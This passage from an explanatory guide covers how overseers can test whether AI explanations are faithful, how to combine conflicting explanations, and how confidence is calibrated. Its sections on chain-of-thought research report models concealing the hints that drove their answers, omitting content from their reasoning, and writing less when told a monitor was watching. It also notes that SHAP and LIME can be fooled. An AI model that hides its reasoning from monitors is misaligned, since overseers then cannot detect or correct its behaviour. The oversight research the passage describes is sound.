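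Later tests replaced the human investigator with an AI agent. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and used an agent to compare auditing tools. Anthropic reports using an agent to test natural language autoencoders on a model with the same kind of hidden objective as in the 2025 exercise. Without access to the training data, the agent found the cause 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder's descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them. This is a real improvement, but the agent still failed in most attempts, and it can read far more text than a person can.

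No published trial appears to have measured how many errors people catch when they check individual outputs with activation-based explanations. Even accurate information about a model's internals might not be enough to fix its mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compared four internal methods for correcting a language model's errors in a safety-critical task and concluded that the methods could not correct those errors, even though the model's internal representations were nearly perfect.

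## How can an overseer tell whether an explanation is true of the model?

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the model's output, and plausible if it convinces the person reading it. It can be one without the other. Suppose a bank's software lists high debt as the reason for refusing a loan. Most loan officers will find that convincing, because debt is a common reason for refusal. But if the model relied on the applicant's district instead, the explanation is false, and the same officers might mistake the true one for a software fault.

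Asking people whether an explanation makes sense therefore can't establish that it is faithful. Researchers also can't compare the explanation with the model's real reasons, because a large neural network leaves no readable record of them. Instead, they change the input, the model or the training data and check whether the explanation fits what happens.

### Deleting the features that supposedly matter

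The most direct test is to remove the features with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls. If the explanation is faithful, removing these features should lower the output more than removing low-scoring ones does. In the loan example, replacing the applicant's debt with the reference value lowers the risk more than replacing income does, so an explanation that ranks debt first passes.

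This test can make a true explanation look false. If a head scan shows two bleeds, covering one barely changes the haemorrhage score, so a heatmap that correctly marks that bleed looks wrong. Running the test in reverse helps, because the score stays high when the software hides everything except the marked bleed.

Some explanations pass deletion tests too easily. An occlusion score is the fall in output after a feature is deleted, so occlusion scores always match a test that deletes one feature at a time in the same way. The test result also depends on the reference values, as SHAP values do. If the reference is the typical debt-consolidation customer, "deleting" the applicant's debt replaces it with that customer's debt and has no effect.

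A harder problem is that deletion creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. A grey square over part of a scan may lower the score because the model was never trained on one, rather than because it hides a bleed. Researchers can retrain the model on scans with grey squares, but then they are testing a different model. For example, a loan model retrained without debt might use the applicant's district to predict as well as the original did, and someone could wrongly conclude that the original ignored debt.

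### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, altered the model instead of the image. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the output, and redrew the heatmap at each step. Randomising the weights destroys what the model has learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change.

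When researchers randomised a model's layers, plain gradient heatmaps changed, as did those from a method called Grad-CAM. But guided backpropagation, which produces sharper pictures, gave almost the same heatmap after they randomised the layers nearest the output. Some heatmaps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. The outline of a bird seems a sensible explanation for the label "bird", so a viewer could easily approve of a heatmap that has little to do with the model.

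Passing this test shows only that a heatmap depends on the model's weights in some way. The heatmap can still highlight the wrong region. The test also assesses a method in general, not the explanation of one patient's scan. A hospital would normally depend on the vendor to run the test, as with gradient heatmaps.

### Planting a known cause

Researchers can also build a model whose reasons they already know. For example, they could print a small letter in the corner of every training scan that shows a bleed. If the trained model then flags healthy scans whenever someone adds the letter, the letter is causing the flags, and a faithful heatmap should mark that corner. Researchers need to check the model's behaviour first, because if the model never learned to use the letter, a heatmap that leaves it out is correct.

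Planted causes tend to be simple and confined to one place, so they are easier to find than many natural ones. A method that finds a letter planted in the corner of an image may still miss a difference in contrast between two scanners, because that difference affects every pixel.

### Predicting the model's behaviour on changed inputs

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. The loan model's SHAP scores were 0.20 for income and 0.40 for debt. LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood gave 0.30 and 0.50. If the loan officer predicts the effect of each change by subtracting its score from the original risk of 0.80, the SHAP scores give predicted risks of 0.60 for the income change and 0.40 for the debt change, while the LIME scores give 0.50 and 0.30.

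| Change to the application | Model's actual risk | Predicted from SHAP | Predicted from LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt cut to €5,000 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Income raised to €35,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Both changes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

LIME predicts both single changes correctly and the combined change badly, and SHAP does the opposite. Neither calculation contains an error. SHAP divides up the total difference from the reference applicant, while the narrow LIME fit describes how the model behaves for applicants close to this one. So an explanation can be faithful for one purpose and misleading for another. An overseer who wants to know what would happen if the debt were lower needs an explanation that passes the test for that kind of change.

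Researchers can run the same test with people by showing them an explanation and asking them to predict the model's next output. The test needs a comparison group that sees no explanation, because people can guess without one that a bank's model penalises debt. If people who saw the explanation predict poorly, it may be false or they may have misunderstood it.

All of these predictions cover only the inputs that someone thought to try, and a developer with something to hide can exploit that. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a study of credit scoring, Pratama and Tseng (2026) note that an adversary can fool both SHAP and LIME, because both query the model with artificial inputs that differ from real data. A lender could build a model that discriminates by district on real applications but not on ones that look artificial. An auditor would do better to compare real applicants who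 have nearly identical finances but live in different districts.

### Planted hints in written reasoning

For a language model that writes out its reasoning, the planted cause can be a hint in the prompt. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions along with worked examples. In some prompts, they reordered the options so that the right answer in every example was "A". In others, the user suggested an answer. These cues led the models to choose wrong answers more often, lowering accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. The written reasoning supported the wrong answers with arguments about the question. Only one of the 426 such explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the cue.

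Those models wrote out reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. Later "reasoning models" are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, so their text might be a better record of how they reach an answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata.

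1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the written reasoning acknowledges using the hint, with an adjustment for switches that would have occurred by chance.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both rates were lower on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

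The design gives unusually direct evidence because the two prompts differ only in the hint. But a model can use a hint without writing anything down, so the result may apply less to problems that a model can solve only by writing out intermediate steps. A high score would also be limited evidence, because a developer could train a model to acknowledge hints without making the rest of its reasoning any more faithful. The figures are for two models from early 2025, so they can't serve as disclosure rates for current ones.

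If an explanation doesn't mention a factor, such as the applicant's district in a loan refusal, the overseer has only weak evidence that the factor played no part.

### How far visible reasoning could be relied on in late 2026

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two properties of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. The paper treats faithfulness separately. A text could be easy to follow and contain every step the answer requires, even though the model reached the answer some other way.

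Monitoring a model's reasoning looked fairly promising at first. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned longer, and that reading the reasoning worked far better than watching only actions and final outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little ability to control what their reasoning showed. OpenAI considered this reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning will have trouble hiding anything in it.

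The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

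One such property is a model's need to write down its working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes AISI's tests of the hardest mathematics that models could solve without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model AISI had tested. Both times are estimates, and mathematics may not be typical of other work. Still, a model with this ability can solve a difficult problem without leaving the overseer any steps to inspect.

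AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. This is evidence that models can omit content when told to, but 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI gave no figure for how often they do so unprompted in ordinary use. OpenAI's tests suggest that the ability could matter in practice, since its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

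In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) looked for the causes of the same two abilities: solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what the reasoning contains. The first improved when the base model was better at predicting text, and with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, could increase the second, as could training on text generated by models. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. If they are right, the work that makes models more capable also causes this problem, and developers can't avoid it just by leaving out one harmful training step.

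Training can also make a model's written reasoning less faithful in subtle ways. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warns that rewarding good-looking final answers may also affect the reasoning, because some of the same weights produce both. Even a developer who uses the reasoning to find and fix flaws in training may, over many training runs, come to favour models whose reasoning doesn't reveal such flaws.

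AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. Its *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Monitoring can fail even when the model's reasoning is faithful, because a busy overseer can skim past a plain admission. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, the last being that the monitor catches the harm.

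On this evidence, an overseer should give bad signs in the reasoning more weight than good ones. Seeing the model invent a figure is a strong reason to reject the output. The overseer learns much less from reasoning that looks clean, particularly when the task was short enough for the model to do without writing out its steps.

### An audit of written credit explanations

A written explanation can also be wrong when a language model only has to describe another system's calculation. Pratama and Tseng trained a credit model on a public set of 32,581 loan applications and explained its predictions with SHAP and LIME. Their software combined the two sets of scores and passed the four highest-scoring features to Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft. The prompt also included the applicant's profile and whether each feature raised or lowered the risk. Phi-2 had to turn the four features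 and their effects into a few sentences.

They then checked one of the resulting texts against the stored scores in three ways:

- membership: every feature that the text names must be among those supplied as drivers;
- direction: the text must say correctly whether each named feature raised or lowered the risk;
- coverage: the text must name the feature with the largest score.

The applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model put the risk of default at 94%.

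| Feature | Stored score | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raises risk (+0.3297, the largest) | Not mentioned |
| Renting | Raises risk | Raises risk |
| Venture purpose | Lowers risk (−0.0720) | Raises risk |
| Income | Lowers risk (−0.0569) | Raises risk |
| Age | Lowers risk (−0.0092) | Raises risk |

The text failed all three checks. It gave the wrong direction for three of the four features it named, and one of those three, age, was not among the supplied drivers. It also left out the obvious problem, a loan as large as the applicant's annual income. Yet it was fluent and gave the right overall level of risk, so Pratama and Tseng think it would pass a casual review. They also cite research in which readers preferred language models' explanations to tables of scores, so a wrong text is more dangerous than a wrong table.

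They argue that Phi-2's general beliefs about credit overrode the scores in the prompt. That could explain what Phi-2 said about the venture loan, which many people would consider risky. It doesn't explain what Phi-2 said about income, because they list "high income is good" among those beliefs, and that belief would have produced the right direction. Phi-2 had been told that the risk was high, so perhaps it presented every feature it named as a reason for high risk.

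Pratama and Tseng stress that this single case gives no failure rate. Phi-2 dates from 2023 and is much smaller than the leading models of 2026, which may well make this mistake much less often. The case shows that correct information in the prompt doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Software can run all three checks without human review and replace a failed text with sentences from a fixed template.

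Passing the checks would show only that the text matched the scores. The scores could still misdescribe the credit model, and SHAP and LIME differed considerably here on which features mattered most. The text was also bound to be incomplete, because Phi-2 was given only the top four features, which on average accounted for 72.3% of the total attribution for an applicant.

### When an unfaithful explanation still helps

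One might reply that a loan officer doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer. The officer has to decide whether the applicant is likely to repay, and an explanation can help by pointing to relevant evidence. If the text had said that the loan equalled a year's income, the officer could have confirmed it on the application form and seen why it mattered. That would have been useful even if the credit model had ignored the loan amount.

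Faithful explanations can also leave out evidence that matters. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, a previous default ranked sixteenth of seventeen features because the lender's loan grade already reflected the applicant's credit history. A faithful explanation could omit the default, and a loan officer who relied on the explanation would miss an important fact about the applicant.

The reply is sound if the overseer is judging a single output and can check the evidence without trusting the model, and if that evidence bears on whether the output is right. The audited text mostly failed the last condition. The officer could confirm that the applicant earned $92,000, but the form would not show whether that income raised or lowered the risk.

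The reply doesn't work when the question is about the model itself. Suppose a lender's model refuses people because of their district, but its explanations always cite debt, and the refused applicants do have large debts. Each loan officer confirms the debt on the form and lets the refusal stand. The safety team reads a thousand of these explanations and concludes that the model refuses people because of debt. To discover the discrimination, the team would need a faithful explanation or a direct test of how the model treats similar applicants from different districts.

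## How can several explanations be combined into one?

Aggregating explanations means combining several into one. This may help a loan officer who gets different reasons from SHAP and LIME for the same refusal, or a bank's safety team that has a separate explanation for each of several thousand refusals and can't read them all. Combining explanations always leaves less to read, but it improves accuracy only under certain conditions.

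### How often explanation methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. They considered two methods to disagree if the top features were different, were ranked differently or had effects in opposite directions. Differences in scores alone didn't count, because 24 of the 25 thought scores from different methods weren't directly comparable.

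Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement. Four of them look only at each method's *k* highest-scoring features. Suppose two methods explain a refused loan, and *k* is 3:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loan amount, raises risk | Debt, raises risk |
| 2 | Debt, raises risk | Loan amount, raises risk |
| 3 | Income, lowers risk | Income, raises risk |

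- Feature agreement is the share of top features that the two lists have in common, |top features of A ∩ top features of B| / *k*. Here it is 3/3.
- Rank agreement is the share that also have the same position. Only income does, so it is 1/3.
- Sign agreement is the share that appear in both lists with the same direction, which is 2/3.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same direction, and here it is zero.

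The other two measures compare how the methods order the features the user cares about. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, which is 2/3 in the example. Rank correlation ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones, and is 0.5 here. The same two explanations therefore agree completely, partly or not at all, depending on the measure.

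Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six methods: a form of SHAP, LIME and four methods based on gradients. They used eight models, by the paper's count, and four datasets. The datasets were records of criminal defendants from COMPAS (a US tool for predicting reoffending), German credit applications, news articles and photographs. Agreement was very low for the news articles, where every word is a feature. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations. On photographs divided into large patches, LIME and SHAP shared about 95% of their top patches. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that score individual pixels, produced rankings with a correlation of 0.001.

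Agreement between explanations can be high by chance when a dataset has few features. The COMPAS data have only seven, and the main comparison used the top five. Two lists of five features drawn at random from seven would share 71% of them on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 on these data is about what chance would produce.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. Their most common reasons were that one method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%) and that one explanation matched their intuition (32%). Relying on intuition favours plausible explanations, which may be false. Of the fourteen participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding and only two proposed measuring faithfulness. A loan officer with no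 training in these methods is unlikely to be better at choosing between conflicting explanations.

Two methods can also give different explanations without either being wrong, because they measure different things. SHAP and LIME did so for the refused applicant who earned €20,000 and owed €30,000.

Developers can also reduce disagreement between explanations by changing the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks with a penalty for disagreement between two gradient methods. On housing data, the two methods' pairwise rank agreement rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad, which the penalty did not cover, rose from 56% to 79%. The networks lost some accuracy but were still more accurate than linear models. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that the penalty may push a network towards a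 linear model, in which features don't interact. If so, the methods agree because the model has become easier to describe, which is a real improvement. A bank that buys its model from a vendor can't retrain it, though, so it has to work with the explanations it gets.

### Equally accurate models give different reasons

Explanations can also differ because the models differ, even when the predictions are the same. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five types of model on each of 24 datasets. Four were built from decision trees, and the fifth was logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The study compared the models' SHAP explanations only where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' explanations was below 0.5. The average correlation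 was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions between features, which trees can represent and logistic regression can't. That is plausible, but the study used one SHAP algorithm for the trees and another for logistic regression, which may account for some of the gap. A follow-up experiment found perfect agreement between XGBoost models, which are tree-based, that differed only in their random seed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice.

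When XGBoost and logistic regression models both rated COMPAS defendants high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in the XGBoost model and age in the logistic regression. Each explanation may be fully faithful to its own model. If a court uses the XGBoost model, an average of the two explanations would describe neither that model nor the logistic regression.

Averaging across models makes sense if the system itself averages their predictions. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows this for integrated gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. For B models f₁ to f_B and any feature *j*,

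IGⱼ(x, (1/B) Σ f_b) = (1/B) Σ IGⱼ(x, f_b)

Averaging the explanations of several models gives the same result as explaining the averaged model, because gradients and sums are both linear. The same is true of Shapley values with a fixed baseline, since the formula only adds, subtracts and multiplies by constants. A bank that scores applicants with the average of five models can therefore explain each model separately and average the results to get an exact explanation of the combined score.

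### Averaging scores

To combine several methods' explanations of one model, software usually rescales the scores first and then averages them feature by feature. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, divide each method's scores by the sum of their absolute values and take a weighted average:

combined score = Σ wₘ × (rescaled score from method *m*), with weights wₘ ≥ 0 that sum to 1

They credit Bhatt and colleagues (2020) with showing that combined explanations can be more consistent and harder to manipulate.

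The way scores are rescaled can change the combined explanation. For the refused applicant, SHAP gives income and debt scores of 0.20 and 0.40, while LIME gives them 0.30 and 0.50. Popoola and Sheppard's rule converts the SHAP scores to 0.33 and 0.67 and the LIME scores to 0.375 and 0.625, which average to about 0.35 for income and 0.65 for debt. Pratama and Tseng's credit software instead sets each method's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1. With only two features, that rule would give income a score of 0 under both methods, as if the applicant's low income had made no difference.

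The case for averaging rests on a short piece of algebra. Suppose a feature has a true score *t*, and M methods give it scores a₁ to a_M with mean ā. Each method's error has two parts:

aₘ − t = (aₘ − ā) + (ā − t)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the methods eliminates the cross term, because the differences from the mean add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

(ā − t)² = (1/M) Σ (aₘ − t)² − (1/M) Σ (aₘ − ā)²

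The mean explanation's squared error equals the methods' average squared error minus the spread among their explanations. Its error therefore can't exceed their average, and for a given average it falls as the methods disagree more. It can still be larger than the best method's error.

The loan model provides a test because its response to a changed application is known. In the last section, the officer predicted the risk after a change by subtracting the changed feature's score from 0.80. Averaging the unscaled SHAP and LIME scores gives 0.25 for income and 0.45 for debt.

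| Change to the application | Actual risk | SHAP | LIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt cut to €5,000 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Income raised to €35,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Both changes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Total squared error | | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.015 |

The two methods' total squared errors average 0.030. Subtracting their spread of 0.015 gives the averaged explanation a total squared error of 0.015, which is lower than either method's. But the averaged explanation gets all three predictions slightly wrong, while LIME was exactly right about each single change and SHAP was exactly right about the combined one. An officer who knows which method suits which question would do better to choose between them than to average them.

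Decker and colleagues (2024) proposed calculating the weights that optimise a chosen measure of quality, such as faithfulness or robustness. In the loan example, if LIME has weight *w* and SHAP has weight 1 − *w*, the total squared error is 0.02(1 − *w*)² + 0.04*w*². Its minimum is about 0.013, at *w* = 1/3. The improvement over equal weights is small, and it depends on counting the three changes equally. For an officer who only wants to know what would happen if the applicant paid off debt, the best weight for LIME is 1.

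Averaging can't remove an error that all the methods share. If every method scores debt 0.10 too high, the spread is zero and the average is also 0.10 too high. SHAP and LIME are likely to share some errors because both query the model with artificial inputs. A lender who exploits this to distort both explanations also distorts their average.

Combining a stable method with less stable ones can also produce a less stable result than using the best method alone. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) averaged explanations from a nearest-neighbour model, a random forest and a neural network. They measured stability as the average rank correlation between the explanation of a case and the explanations of slightly altered copies. On a dataset of bank customers, the three sets of explanations scored 52%, 74% and 79%, and the averaged explanations scored 66%. Vascotto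 and colleagues had already excluded LIME and SHAP as too unstable. On the same neural network, LIME scored 33% and SHAP 10%.

Opposite signs cause a more serious problem. If one method gives income +0.4 and another gives it −0.4, the average is zero, and the loan officer will conclude that income didn't matter. Yet both methods gave it a large score, and both may have been correct, because an income of €20,000 raises the risk compared with an income of €35,000 and lowers it compared with one of €12,000. Vascotto and colleagues acknowledge the same flaw in their own average, since two scores of *v* and one of −2*v* also cancel, and leave a better rule to future work. A chart that shows each method's score next to the average, like the one in their paper, would at least let the officer see the conflict.

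### Voting on ranks and on claims

Software can avoid comparing scores by combining only the rankings. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) does this with LIME, SHAP and anchors (rules describing when the output stays the same).

1. Rate each method's explanation of the case for simplicity, faithfulness and stability.
2. Turn the three ratings into one weight for each method.
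3. For each method, give the feature in position *r* a value of 1/r² (1 for first place, 0.25 for second, 0.11 for third) and multiply it by the method's weight.
4. Add up each feature's points and sort the features by their totals.

One formula that worked well for the weights, called TOPSIS, starts from two imaginary explanations. One has the best rating found on every measure, and the other has the worst. A method's weight is then

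(distance from worst) / (distance from best + distance from worst)

The weights can decide which feature ranks first. Suppose SHAP ranks the features debt, income, age; LIME ranks them income, debt, age; and the anchors rank them income, age, debt. With weights of 0.5 for SHAP, 0.2 for LIME and 0.3 for the anchors, income ranks first with 0.63 points to debt's 0.58. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, debt ranks first with 0.67 points to income's 0.55. A small change in how the software rates the methods would therefore change the main reason the applicant hears.

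Chatterjee and colleagues wanted a combined explanation that would never come last on any of their three ratings. It mostly succeeded in tests on five or ten cases from each of five datasets. On the German credit data, it was simpler than SHAP's explanation but less stable and slightly less faithful. On another credit dataset, it tied for last in faithfulness. Few of the differences in faithfulness were statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few cases. Rankings also leave out direction, so the officer learns that income mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

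A combined ranking can make methods appear to agree when they don't. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but only one of their top three. LIME's most important feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Pratama and Tseng conclude that averaging two such rankings produces an order that reflects the rescaling rather than agreement between the methods. They suggest combining only sets of features, for example by listing those that both methods place in the top ten. An officer would learn less from an unordered list, but both methods would support every feature on it.

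Scores and rankings can't express a condition such as "debt matters mainly when income is low". *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) combines written explanations instead. A language model writes many explanations of the patterns in a dataset, using differently worded prompts and with some features hidden each time. Language-model agents then split every explanation into separate claims, match claims that mean the same thing and keep those that appear in more than half of the explanations. Li calls an explanation faithful if it matches the true patterns in the data, so the combined explanation is useful for learning about borrowers but doesn't explain the model that a bank already uses.

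A majority vote removes mistakes that the runs make independently. Suppose each of 11 runs has a 30% chance of including a certain false claim. If the runs are independent, the claim gets a majority only about 8% of the time. If they all make the mistake together, the claim gets a majority 30% of the time. Li's runs use the same language model and paraphrases of one starting prompt, so they probably share many mistakes. The vote also discards any true condition that appears in only 40% of the runs.

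The majority account may combine claims that no single run put together. Suppose one explanation contains claims A and B, another A and C, and a third B and C. Each claim appears in two of the three explanations, so the final account contains all three. This might be fine if the claims are "debt raises risk", "income lowers risk" and "debt is irrelevant for high earners". But if A and B together make C unlikely, the officer gets a contradictory account, even though each claim in it appeared in most of the explanations.

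The tests of these averaging and voting methods used computed measures, such as stability, faithfulness and prediction error. Li says that whether people find the explanations useful is a question for future work. So these results can't show whether a loan officer would catch more wrong refusals with a combined explanation than with a single one.

### Showing the disagreement

Instead of hiding the conflict in an average, software can report how large it is. Thackshanaramana proposes an Explanation Reliability Score for this purpose. It takes *k* models that make the same prediction about a case *x*, calculates the rank correlation ρᵢⱼ between the SHAP explanations of each pair, and averages over all the pairs:

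R(x) = [ 2 / (k(k − 1)) ] × Σ ρᵢⱼ

| Score | Agreement between models | What to do with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | High | Report it |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Moderate | Report it as tentative and disclose the uncertainty |
| Below 0.5 | Low | Don't treat any single explanation as definitive |

Thackshanaramana checked the score by calculating it from four models and comparing the result with a fifth. Explanations that scored above 0.7 had an 89.2% chance of agreeing with the fifth model's, compared with 34.1% for those below 0.5. Thackshanaramana describes the score as a heuristic without formal guarantees, and the thresholds come from the study's own data, so a bank would have to check them on its own applications.

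The choice of models affects the score. With four tree-based models and logistic regression, six of the ten pairs compare two tree-based models. If those six pairs correlate at 0.95 and the four pairs with logistic regression at only 0.40, the score is 0.73. The explanation would then count as reliable even though the explanations from logistic regression differ from the rest. A bank could avoid this by reporting the lowest correlation as well as the average.

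An XGBoost explanation can have a low score and still describe XGBoost perfectly, because other models may reach the same answer by different routes. The officer learns from the low score that the stated reason depends on which model the bank happened to choose, so it is weak evidence about the applicant. The officer might then look harder at the application. The score requires several models, which a hospital with one purchased scan-reading tool doesn't have.

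*Dissenting Explanations* (2023) tested a more direct approach on people who were trying to spot fake reviews. They could see a model's prediction and explanation alongside an explanation from another model that disagreed. This reduced overreliance without lowering overall accuracy. Unlike the computed measures, this result concerns human decisions, but it supports showing people the conflict rather than merging the two explanations into one.

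### Summarising explanations of many outputs

A safety team that wants to know how a model treats thousands of applicants can start by choosing a few cases to read. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, proposed SP-LIME for this. It first gives each feature an overall importance, the square root of the sum of its absolute scores across all cases. It then picks cases one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most importance not yet covered. If the first case involves debt and income, another case with the same two features adds nothing, so the next pick will be one in which a different feature mattered.

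Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME with online workers who had to choose the better of two text classifiers. Those who saw cases picked by SP-LIME chose correctly more often than those who saw random cases. This is fairly close to a safety team's job because the workers were judging a whole system. But cases selected for variety don't show how common each pattern is. If one of ten selected refusals depended on the applicant's district, the team can't tell how many other refusals did too.

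Averaging the scores of all cases takes frequency into account, but positive and negative scores can cancel out here too. Suppose age adds 0.3 to the predicted risk of each of 500 women and subtracts 0.3 from that of each of 500 men. The average score for age is zero, so age would come last in a report sorted by average scores. The average absolute score is 0.3, which shows that age matters. But it would also be 0.3 if age added 0.3 to everyone's predicted risk, so the team also needs the signed average for each group.

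The problem is harder to notice when the groups differ in size. With 900 women and 100 men, the average is +0.24. This looks like a slightly weaker version of the effect for women, and a reader can't tell from it that the effect for men is the opposite.

In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, income had the third-largest average absolute SHAP score across 100 applicants, but its more common direction applied to only 53% of them. This may be partly due to a legitimate interaction between income and loan size, in which a given income raises the risk of someone who wants a large loan and lowers it for someone who wants a small one. A summary that says "income lowers risk" would be wrong for about half of these applicants.

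The team also has to choose the right groups. Popoola and Sheppard warn that a model can look fair when auditors check race and gender separately but still treat Black women differently. They therefore compare combinations of characteristics, although what they compare is how stable each group's explanations are, not the scores themselves. Some combinations contain very few people, so their averages are noisy. To steady them, Popoola and Sheppard pull each group's average towards the overall average:

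adjusted average = α × (group average) + (1 − α) × (overall average), where α = n / (n + λ)

Here *n* is the number of people in the group with the same true outcome, the overall average covers everyone with that outcome, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. If λ is 40 and the overall average stability is 0.9, a group of 10 people with an average of 0.5 gets an adjusted average of 0.82. The adjustment prevents false alarms, but it would also hide most of a real problem in a group that small. An auditor should also see the unadjusted figure and the group's size.

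Rules can preserve conditions that averages lose. GLocalX, which Setzu and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts with rules that each explain one decision and repeatedly merges similar ones into a shorter set. Suppose the rule for one refusal is "debt above €25,000 and income below €22,000", and the rule for another is "debt above €28,000 and income below €25,000". A simple merger gives "debt above €25,000 and income below €25,000". The merged rule is easier to read than the two originals, but it also covers an applicant with €26,000 of debt and an income of €24,000, whom neither of them covered. The team has to run the model on such applicants to find out whether it refuses them.

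For systems that produce text, the records may be conversations or logs of actions, which don't come with feature scores. A language model can summarise each record, then summarise groups of summaries, until a person can read the result. In 2025 Anthropic described such a system for monitoring how people used its models to operate computers. A person reading the summaries can spot misuse that looks harmless in any one record, like thousands of automated clicks on advertisements.

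Each layer of summarizing can lose details. If each layer keeps a rare but important detail 80% of the time, the detail survives three layers only 51% of the time. Reviewers can limit the loss by linking each statement in the final summary to the original records and by checking a random sample of records for anything the summary left out.

Links to the records won't help if the explanations in them are false. The lender's model, for example, always cited debt when it refused people because of their district.

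## What makes a model's stated confidence reliable?

A confidence score is easier to test than an explanation, because a hospital usually finds out whether a patient had a bleed, and a bank finds out whether a borrower repaid. A safety team that records these results should compare them with the scores to check both whether the scores match the model's accuracy and whether right outputs get higher scores than wrong ones, because a model can pass either test and fail the other.

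### Calibration

By the definition in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every level *c*,

Pr(output is right | confidence = *c*) = *c*

The reliability of a model's stated confidence can't be checked from a single output, which is either right or wrong. Checking it means measuring how often outputs with similar scores are right. Some tools report the probability of a finding instead of confidence in the output. For example, if a head CT tool gives a 10% probability of haemorrhage and leaves the scan unflagged, its confidence in "no bleed" is 90%.

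A reliability diagram compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Each point represents a bin of outputs with similar confidence, with the bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

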